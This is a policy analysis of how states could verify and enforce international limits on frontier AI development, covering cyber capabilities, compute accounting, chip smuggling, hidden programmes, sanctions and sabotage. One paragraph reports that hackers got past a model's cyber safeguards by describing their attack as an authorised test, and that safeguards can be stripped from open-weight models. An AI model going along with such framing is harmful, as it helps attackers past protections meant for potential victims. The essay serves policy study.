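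A state with a better model gains the most against targets that weaker models can't break into, but in an open race its lead doesn't last long. AISI found that the best open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cyber ability. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards.

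A state that secretly broke a shared limit could keep its lead for longer than it could without one. Competitors normally catch up by building better models, but states that kept the limit would have stopped doing that. Their defenders could search for flaws only with permitted models, while the state with a covert programme could go on finding flaws that those models miss. Its lead would then last until somebody discovered the programme or stole the model. A state would therefore gain more from cheating when the others complied more fully.

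But this probably would not amount to a decisive advantage, because the most valuable targets are secret. An attacker cannot rehearse against a military network whose layout it does not know, and the network may have no connection to the internet. The models in AISI's tests could also fail and try again without alerting anyone, whereas a state that wanted to disable a rival's forces all at once would need nearly every attack to work the first time. If it had to take down ten separate networks and had an 80% chance with each, it would succeed against all ten only about 11% of the time.

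A spy can accept much worse odds. A state with a lead in models is therefore more likely to gain years of better intelligence than to win a single victory, unless the models improve enough to overcome live defenders and unfamiliar systems almost every time. No public test comes close to showing that yet, though AISI suspects that the Astra models can do more than it has measured.

### What a limit on development would leave alone

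A cap on new models would not restrain most of the operations described above. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that models throughout 2025 already had sophisticated cyber abilities. The hackers who used ARTEX in October ran it mostly on DeepSeek, although stronger American models had come out months earlier. No treaty could recall the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow people to keep using existing AI.

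An existing model can also become more dangerous without new training. When testers gave GPT-5.3 Codex more tokens for the tasks it had failed, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work. AISI also expects the model to do better with better supporting software or a person guiding it. A state could therefore fully comply with a limit on training while its hackers became steadily more effective.

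A limit on use would be harder to check than a limit on training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs at least $120 million and occupies thousands of chips for months, while GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy cost $168. An inspector who counts chips and reads electricity meters could not detect a run that small. AI companies can refuse to help attackers, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a government with its own copy of a model can remove such safeguards, and the hackers in the Taiwan campaign got past their model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised test.

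A limit on development would still be of some use. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and the next generation passed every completed attempt, so a cap set just below Astra would have delayed that ability for everyone. A cap set today would be too late for that, but it could delay whatever later models can do to networks with live defenders. It would also give organisations time to fix the flaws that present models can find.

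A state also has less to gain from breaking a limit if permitted models can already do some of what it wants. In the earlier example, a state expected 60 from an undetected lead and 10 from mutual restraint, and would keep the limit only if the chance of detection was at least 45%. Suppose that 15 of those 60 come from spying that it could do equally well with permitted models. It would get those 15 whether or not it cheated, and even if it was caught, so only 45 depends on the covert programme. If the programme still costs 5 and the penalty is still 40, the break-even chance falls to (45 − 5 − 10) / (45 + 40), or about 35%. In cyber operations, most of the remaining gain would come from breaking into hardened networks and finding new zero-days, which intelligence agencies value more than almost anyone else in a government does.

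## Whether a secret programme could be found

In the worked example of the compliance condition, a government kept a shared limit only if it expected at least a 45% chance of being caught in time. Whether inspectors could achieve that chance depends on three tasks that Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish: keeping the chips they already monitor within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that somebody has already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third task to fail first.

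*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that a state can use with little or no access from those that the inspected state has to approve. For example, a government can photograph a rival's data centres from orbit without asking, but it needs the rival's permission to count the chips inside.

### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

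States would first declare their AI chips and move them into monitored data centres. In the strictest version, inspectors have permanent access to the machines. Tamper-proof cameras watch the chips, meters record their power use and network traffic, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results match. If inspectors can't establish what a machine is doing, the operator turns it off and the inspectors check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work even under a very low limit, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can always resort to shutting down the building. But they assess only the technology, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections.

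Inspection is harder if data centres are allowed to continue permitted work, because running a model for customers uses the same chips as training a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a kind of audit called compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did, and inspectors check the record and add up the chip-hours they can't explain. The data centre passes if those unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

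A strict limit is much harder to audit than one near the present frontier, because inspectors have to account for more of the chips' work. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^25 operations in a month. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of that month's work, and with 100,000 chips they would have to account for more than 99%. If the cap were 10^26, accounting for about 4% would be enough, even with 100,000 chips.

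*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checking, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but nobody has yet built or tested many of the devices. Until more research is done, they expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers.

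Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. They also suggest restricting the data that can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run a model for customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

The equipment should be affordable. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. For a gigawatt site costing $44 billion, the added cost would be $44 million to $440 million.

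### Bringing new chips under monitoring

Because so few factories make advanced chips, inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. States would normally refuse to transfer chips to anyone outside the system and would stop production at any factory that inspectors couldn't follow. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this sufficient today, since nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips. A secret factory becomes more practical if fewer or simpler chips are enough to break the limit, but it would still be easier to find than a data centre of the size it supplied.

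They do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. No one has run such a system, and the nearest real case, American export controls on chips for China, is discouraging because smugglers have evaded them on a large scale.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one of which starts with chips that have reportedly left legal channels. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI then has to guess what share of diversion has come to light. Its median guess is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. After allowing for false claims and failed deliveries, it gets a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

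The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000. Combining the two methods produces the median of 660,000 mentioned earlier, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The methods agree fairly well, but both rely on press investigations and may include some of the same chips. A ChinaTalk analyst's earlier estimate was 452,000.

Tracing individual shipments finds far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 750 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

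A treaty register would help in cases like that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the difference does not prove it, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did. Under a treaty, the company would have to show inspectors where the processors were.

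Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to cheating under a treaty. China never promised to refuse the chips, selling them in China is legal, and nobody tracked each one from the factory. Many buyers were involved, so the chips are not all in one secret cluster. The estimate is more useful as a warning about how many chips could be missing from the records when a treaty begins.

### Finding chips that are already hidden

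Records can account for most of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

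A chip's owner may be known even when its location isn't. The sites Epoch AI has confirmed hold just 15% of the total, although it was looking only for very large ones.

Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because sites of that size need large and distinctive cooling equipment. Detection is doubtful below that level. In one study, an image-classification program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a small number, and the 10-megawatt figure comes from this study alone. Intelligence agencies may have better, unpublished methods.

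The number of places to search also rises steeply as the sites get smaller. According to an estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit all those above 10 megawatts, but to find the smaller ones they would also have to distinguish them from millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity.

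At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips would pass the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations in about three days, but would need more than nine months to reach 10^26. Satellites might therefore help enforce a cap near today's frontier, but they could not enforce the draft treaty's much lower cap without a good register of chips.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state would be comparatively unlikely to hide a frontier cluster under the sea, because the cost and delay would be severe.

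If a network were scattered over many small sites, the weakness would instead be its technicians, because a government could not be sure that they would all stay silent. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, such a network would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit each one.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. If inspectors could track every new chip, they would only need to search for hidden ones once, at the start of the treaty. Any chips they missed would age and could not be replaced or added to.

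### How long a hidden programme would need

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a US–Chinese agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of it. The estimate assumes that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently.

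The group's median estimate for this hidden project, before it allows for detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In one branch of the scenario, the project has 500,000. Both figures fall within the estimated range of 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the two figures are 0.75% and 0.25% of the total.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, uses a slightly more pessimistic share of 1.5% in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the group calculated that the hidden project would still need more than a decade to become dangerous.

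The main reason is the shortage of chips. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents do AI research in monitored data centres, which is 200 times the compute of a hidden project with 500,000. Work that would take the monitored laboratories one month, if they all worked on it together, would take the hidden project 200 months, or nearly 17 years.

But this holds only if methods stay the same. Suppose that better algorithms multiply what the project gets from each operation by a factor a every year. If the work would take W years with today's methods, the time it actually takes, T, is given by

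(a^T − 1) / ln a = W

The table applies this to work equal to one month of all monitored research. That amount is invented, because nobody knows how much work a dangerous system would require.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | No improvement | 20% better each year | Twice as good each year | Three times as good each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 42 years | 11.8 years | 4.9 years | 3.5 years |
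| 500,000 | 17 years | 7.7 years | 3.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.5 million | 5.6 years | 3.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 2.8 million | 3 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |

The hidden project needs a decade for this amount of work only if it has few chips and its methods improve slowly. The AI Futures Project accepts that algorithms are important. Its plan holds back algorithmic research while letting monitored compute grow, because a new method can leak to a hidden project and the chips in a monitored data centre can't.

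Critics in the online discussion of the plan doubt that this goes far enough. One argues that researchers will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make rules for giant data centres useless. Another participant replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small project could not take full advantage of that progress. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that once ordinary academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between states that distrust each other can work.

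Faster methods also leave less time for discovery. If others have a chance p of finding the project in any year, the chance that they find it before the work is finished is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^T

For the project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, this gives:

| Yearly chance of discovery | q if methods do not improve (17 years) | q if methods double in efficiency each year (3.6 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 17% |
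| 10% | 83% | 32% |
| 20% | 98% | 56% |

If methods don't improve, even a 5% chance of finding the programme each year is enough to pass the 45% needed in the earlier example. Inspectors would need a chance of about 15% each year if methods double in efficiency annually.

### Checking research as well as hardware

If better algorithms can undo a limit on chips, states may want to restrict some AI research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states are complying with such a rule, from code reviews to sting operations.

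The experiments can be very small. About half of the new methods used in two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used fewer than eight H100-equivalents, according to research that Scher cites. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at scale. Researchers on a secret project would therefore eventually want larger clusters, most of which would be monitored under a working treaty.

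Scher therefore favours reviewing the code for training runs on monitored clusters, to check for unfamiliar methods that could advance frontier AI. This could stop a project from developing a method in secret and then exploiting it on declared machines, but it would not stop a project that used only hidden chips.

Researchers are easier to watch than small experiments. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could help advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and look into unexplained career changes. A treaty could also provide payments for whistleblowers and asylum for their families. A US programme for reporting financial fraud gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

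Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 10% if 100 people know and 63% if 1,000 people know.

Automating AI research would weaken this check. At present a secret project needs both experts and chips, but Scher points out that once AI systems can do most AI research, it may need only chips. With very few human staff, the project would have very few people who could inform on it. That is a good reason to have a treaty's other checks working before AI systems can do most of the research.

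The methods vary a lot in how soon states could use them. The table draws on Scher, Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | When it could start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence gathering | Already in use | Small sites leave few signs |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Almost immediately | Staff may be loyal, frightened or good at lying |
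| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | As soon as states admit them | They see only the sites they can enter |
| Signed statements of compliance from staff | Almost immediately | A competent conspiracy can sign them too |
| Automated review of research code | After adapting existing tools | Inspectors must know they have seen all the code |
| Network taps and power sensors | After further research and testing | They must withstand tampering by a state |
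| Chips that report their own location | After further work on chip security | Somebody could extract a chip's secret key and fake its location |

So a treaty signed now would have to rely mostly on inspectors, spies and informants. Scher and Thiergart are still fairly hopeful, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. But governments are more reluctant to give that access than anything else.

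### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this reluctance explains why states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arming is expensive for everyone. An agreement has to make a state's arms visible enough to show that the state is complying. If that visibility also reveals how to defeat those arms, the state is safer without an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in great-power rivalries between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

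The difficulty of detecting violations complicated negotiations over a nuclear test ban in 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Inspections could provide reassurance, but they also created opportunities for espionage. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not cover underground tests.

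An example with invented numbers shows how the problem can prevent an agreement. A state gets 10 from mutual restraint and 2 from an open race, so it will join only if the harm from secrets exposed by inspections is less than 8. Once it has joined, it suffers that harm whether or not it cheats, so it still complies if the chance of timely detection is at least 45%.

| Form of inspection | Chance of timely detection | Cost of exposed secrets | What the state does |
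|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 1 | Joins and cheats |
| Inspectors at declared sites | 35% | 4 | Joins and cheats |
| Inspectors anywhere at short notice | 50% | 12 | Refuses to join |
| The same, with devices that protect secrets | 50% | 6 | Joins and complies |

AI makes inspection harder for governments to accept in some ways. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable models alongside military work, and an inspector who copied a model would have taken what the treaty was meant to control. A complete register of data centres would also give an enemy a list of targets in a war. Classified sites, including those of intelligence agencies, would be the hardest to open to inspectors.

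Computers may offer a partial solution that missiles didn't. Inspectors could use an AI system to examine an organisation's code and report only whether it broke the rules. The two sides could also build a small computing centre that both had checked, and rerun samples of work there without either side removing the data. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* finds that operators should be able to afford the components needed to limit hidden leaks to around a kilobit per second for each rack or group of racks.

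If data could leave a network at only one kilobit per second, copying a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, would take about 250 years, while copying a page of text describing a new training method would take about 16 seconds. Limiting the speed of outgoing data could therefore protect models much better than ideas, which are a large part of what anyone trying to catch up would want to steal.

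### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a bad precedent for a treaty that relies on trust. It banned germ weapons but provided no inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories and factories that developed germ weapons on an enormous scale.

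Outsiders had a warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. The best evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

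The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Even for a staff of 10,000, the whistleblower calculation above would predict almost certain exposure within a year. It fails here because the staff did not decide independently whether to talk. The Soviet state chose them, watched them and controlled whether they could leave the country, so each was far less likely to talk than an employee of an American company.

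A large AI programme would be harder to hide than a germ weapons programme. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips needs at least 100 megawatts of power, and only a few factories in the world can make the chips. Germ weapons need no such scarce component, and a plant that makes them can look much like a vaccine plant. A treaty on AI could also have inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. But a cluster of a few hundred chips is more like a germ laboratory, since it could fit in an ordinary building and has legitimate uses.

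The Soviet case also shows that a government can continue a secret programme for years after others suspect it. Washington had good grounds for concern by 1980, but a senior insider did not confirm the programme's size until nine years later. If evidence about a hidden AI project were equally ambiguous, other states might not agree to act before the project had achieved its aim.

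## What could be done to a state that breaks the limit or refuses to join

Finding a secret programme achieves little unless other governments can then stop it or impose a penalty that outweighs its benefits. In the worked example, a 45% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating because detection also ended the programme. The table uses the same invented numbers, but here a programme can continue after it is found, in which case the state suffers the penalty of 40 and still gets its lead.

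| Chance that others can stop a programme they have found | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 45% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 25% | 82% |
| 0% | no chance is high enough |

If nobody can stop the programme, the penalty has to be at least 45, and detection has to be certain.

Other states can deter a forbidden project by denial, which makes the project fail, or by punishment, which leaves the state pursuing it worse off even if the project succeeds. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on deterrence between AI powers, notes that strategists often consider denial less likely to escalate. Both methods also require an assurance, because a threat deters only if the other side expects to be spared when it cooperates, a point *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. If a state expects the same chip ban whether or not it complies, the threat of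 a ban gives it no reason to comply.

The United States and China can both veto penalties at the UN Security Council, so other states would have to act against them directly.

### Chip and equipment controls

The United States can deny advanced chips to almost any country, with help from the few allies that control the rest of the supply chain. How quickly this hurts the target depends on what it loses. A cloud company can end a customer's access to rented chips almost immediately. A sales ban stops new chips from arriving but leaves the target with those it already owns, which stay useful for years. Controls on chipmaking equipment take even longer to work, because they mainly affect how many chips the target's factories can make later.

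The US rule of November 2026 restricts overseas rentals of AI chips to Chinese companies and requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have AI chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had forecast a share of nearly a third by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). But the rule doesn't cover rentals inside the US, so Chinese companies might rent chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia.

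Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects how many times more AI compute the United States would have than China under two policies. One lets Chinese companies rent American chips through big US cloud companies. The other strictly enforces controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
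|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised rentals | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls would add nearly six months to the American lead in 2030 if China's production grew slowly, but only about two and a half months if it grew fast. These estimates use the earlier rule that each doubling of the compute ratio adds about 3.25 months to the lead.

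The controls may speed up that production. Just Security published this argument against banning the weaker chips that Nvidia designs to comply with export rules. Investors seem to agree, since shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9% the day after the November rule, while shares in the AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai fell. If strict controls caused the fast growth, and growth would have stayed slow under looser ones, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and the United States would have gained only a few years of advantage.

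China would probably pursue self-sufficiency in any case. Its companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Yet ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* notes that Beijing has refused even Nvidia exports that Washington approved. The refusal also counts against Nvidia's long-standing argument that selling China chips will keep it dependent on them.

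Export controls on chipmaking equipment could slow China's factories, but China can stock up before the controls take effect. Dutch sales of advanced lithography machines to China doubled in 2023 and doubled again in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would ban sales of such machines, along with Japanese etching and deposition tools, anywhere in China, but it would not affect the machines already there.

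### Goldstein and Salib's threat of throttling

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Compute is the easiest thing to throttle because Washington already controls much of the supply, but it could also restrict other trade.

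The first part of the argument is plausible, because a limit imposed today would freeze the race while the United States leads. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) argues that China is also adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so it would be accepting a limit just as one of its advantages was growing.

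Suppose a limit that kept China second were worth 10 to Beijing and an open race were worth 14, so Beijing would refuse the limit. If US restrictions reduced the value of racing by 6, to 8, it would sign. But if it expected the restrictions to continue after it signed, the deal would be worth only 4, and it would refuse again. Washington would therefore have to offer to lift restrictions that it now justifies as permanent protection for its lead. Lifting them would also give China more of the chips it would need to break the agreement.

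Washington may be unable to carry out the threat or lift it on schedule. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the Trump administration of auctioning access to American technology to the highest bidder, which makes its restrictions look like something a state could pay to avoid. Tariffs have also become a weaker means of pressure. The Supreme Court removed the legal basis for some of the most extreme ones in February 2026, and the administration fell back on a temporary 10% tariff, according to Fair Observer's *The Illusion of the Grand Bargain* (2026).

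China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of critical minerals. It produces 98% of the world's gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s Asia tour moved to counter China’s critical minerals dominance* (2025). GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* recounts that Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war was effective enough that Trump backed down. The truce that followed included a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals, according to The Business Times.

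The November rule tested that bargain. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but then extended its suspension of export bans on some minerals three days before the suspension was due to lapse. But it kept its licensing system and can still restrict supplies to American buyers at short notice, as Mukherjee points out in *How the US and China are pursuing policies that may ultimately undermine their own leverage*. A separate pause on rare-earth restrictions runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental restrictions*. Beijing's mild response so far suggests that Washington can tighten controls somewhat without losing its minerals. It is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to a threat severe enough to make China accept a limit it didn't want.

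Mineral controls would also be China's main way to punish an American breach, since China can't deny the United States chips. The controls could do harm quickly once stockpiles ran down, but they would weaken as other countries built refineries. The United States has pledged to invest in a gallium refinery in Western Australia. It would be hard to persuade China to accept an agreement in which only the United States could punish a breach, so a shared limit might become less likely if the United States replaced Chinese minerals.

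### Sabotage as deterrence

Sabotage could stop a programme that already has its chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that if a state builds superintelligence and controls it, it can dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to start. The researchers believe the major powers are already in this position, much as they are with nuclear weapons. The threat deters a state only if it is believable and rivals can see a dangerous project and disable it.

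Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to start by spying on AI projects. They say that one unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging service Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. States could later move to inspections.

Jason Ross Arnold replies in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, for example. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the red line, but MIRI objects that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a state can't make that threat credibly until it can see what its rival is doing.

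Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that automated research would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that vague red lines can work. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested this red line.

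A shared limit would settle part of this argument, because a treaty that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP would set a clear line and its inspectors would provide evidence of whether a state had crossed it. MIRI recommends similar red lines at chip factories or large concentrations of compute. Programmes on hidden chips would still be hard to stop, because saboteurs would have to find them first.

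Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks that could disable a state's AI projects. Agents or hackers would first corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which helps to conceal these early attacks. Open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems would come next, then missile strikes, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. A state could protect its data centres by building them underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

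MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch their models' performance closely and can go back to a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed their projects but didn't stop them. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

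Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection instead of research, and because a rival that continues anyway reveals its intentions. They may be right, but a delay helps the enforcers of a limit much less than a halt, as the table of detection chances shows.

Three RAND researchers, including Mazarr, pointed out that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it destroyed, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage. The compliance condition partly supports them, since compliance in the first example required a 75% chance of detection when the only penalty was losing the programme. Sabotage would therefore deter better if combined with sanctions.

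The attacker also has to accept the risk of war. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers whether Chinese threats would hold back the United States and puts rough odds on three steps:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
- If so, it attacks hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

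Multiplying these gives about 25%. The result depends heavily on these guesses, since raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%. One reason for doubt is that attacking another nuclear power's territory would break with decades of caution. But Delaney notes that hackers could start with small attacks and gradually show that the threat is serious.

Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because it has less hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in that position could even prefer a preventive war.

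### How sabotage could lead to war

An attack on a data centre could escalate because its computers might also support the target's economy and armed forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger by publicising the ladder of escalating responses and building data centres far from cities.

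False alarms would remain a serious problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is cheating, and that intelligence agencies detect 80% of cheats but wrongly accuse 10% of honest states. In 1,000 such cases, the agencies would make 80 correct accusations and 90 false ones, so more than half of their accusations would be false. Accusations this unreliable might justify an inspection, but not a missile strike.

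Mazarr fears that each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think an unregulated race would be just as dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that racing raises the risk of escalation, but predicts that deterrence will be temporary because better chips and algorithms will make AI projects smaller and harder for rivals to find.

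Mazarr would instead have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch those projects closely and make their own societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over restricting the pace of AI. This approach could make war less likely, but it would make a shared limit harder to enforce. Mazarr wants countries to hide, disperse and harden their AI infrastructure, as a state planning to cheat would also do.

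The parties could consent in advance to a less violent form of sabotage. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions proposals in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers systems that would degrade automatically if there were credible evidence of a breach. Either mechanism could work faster than sanctions and with less risk than missile strikes. But a state could build new machines without such a mechanism, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

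### What could persuade a state to join

Inducements avoid the risk of war, and they can work on states that never joined and so have broken no promise. MIRI lists inducements only as a subject for further research, so which states they would persuade is largely a matter of judgement.

**Shared access to models** should appeal most to countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which could pay for a programme that stayed a year or two behind the frontier. Reliable access to the best permitted models would give them much of the benefit of such a programme without the expense. They would want a guarantee that the supplier could not cut them off over an unrelated dispute. The supplier would want to run the models itself, because it could withdraw access from a country that broke the limit but could not recover a copy of the weights.

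**Data centres abroad** would suit the Gulf states and perhaps India. The Gulf states have energy and money but need imported chips. The host would need a guaranteed share of the computing power, since a foreign owner could otherwise deny it access. If the leading states placed enough of their own compute abroad, the hosts could also respond to a breach by switching it off. That would give smaller countries some power over the United States and China, which is probably why neither would place its most important machines abroad.

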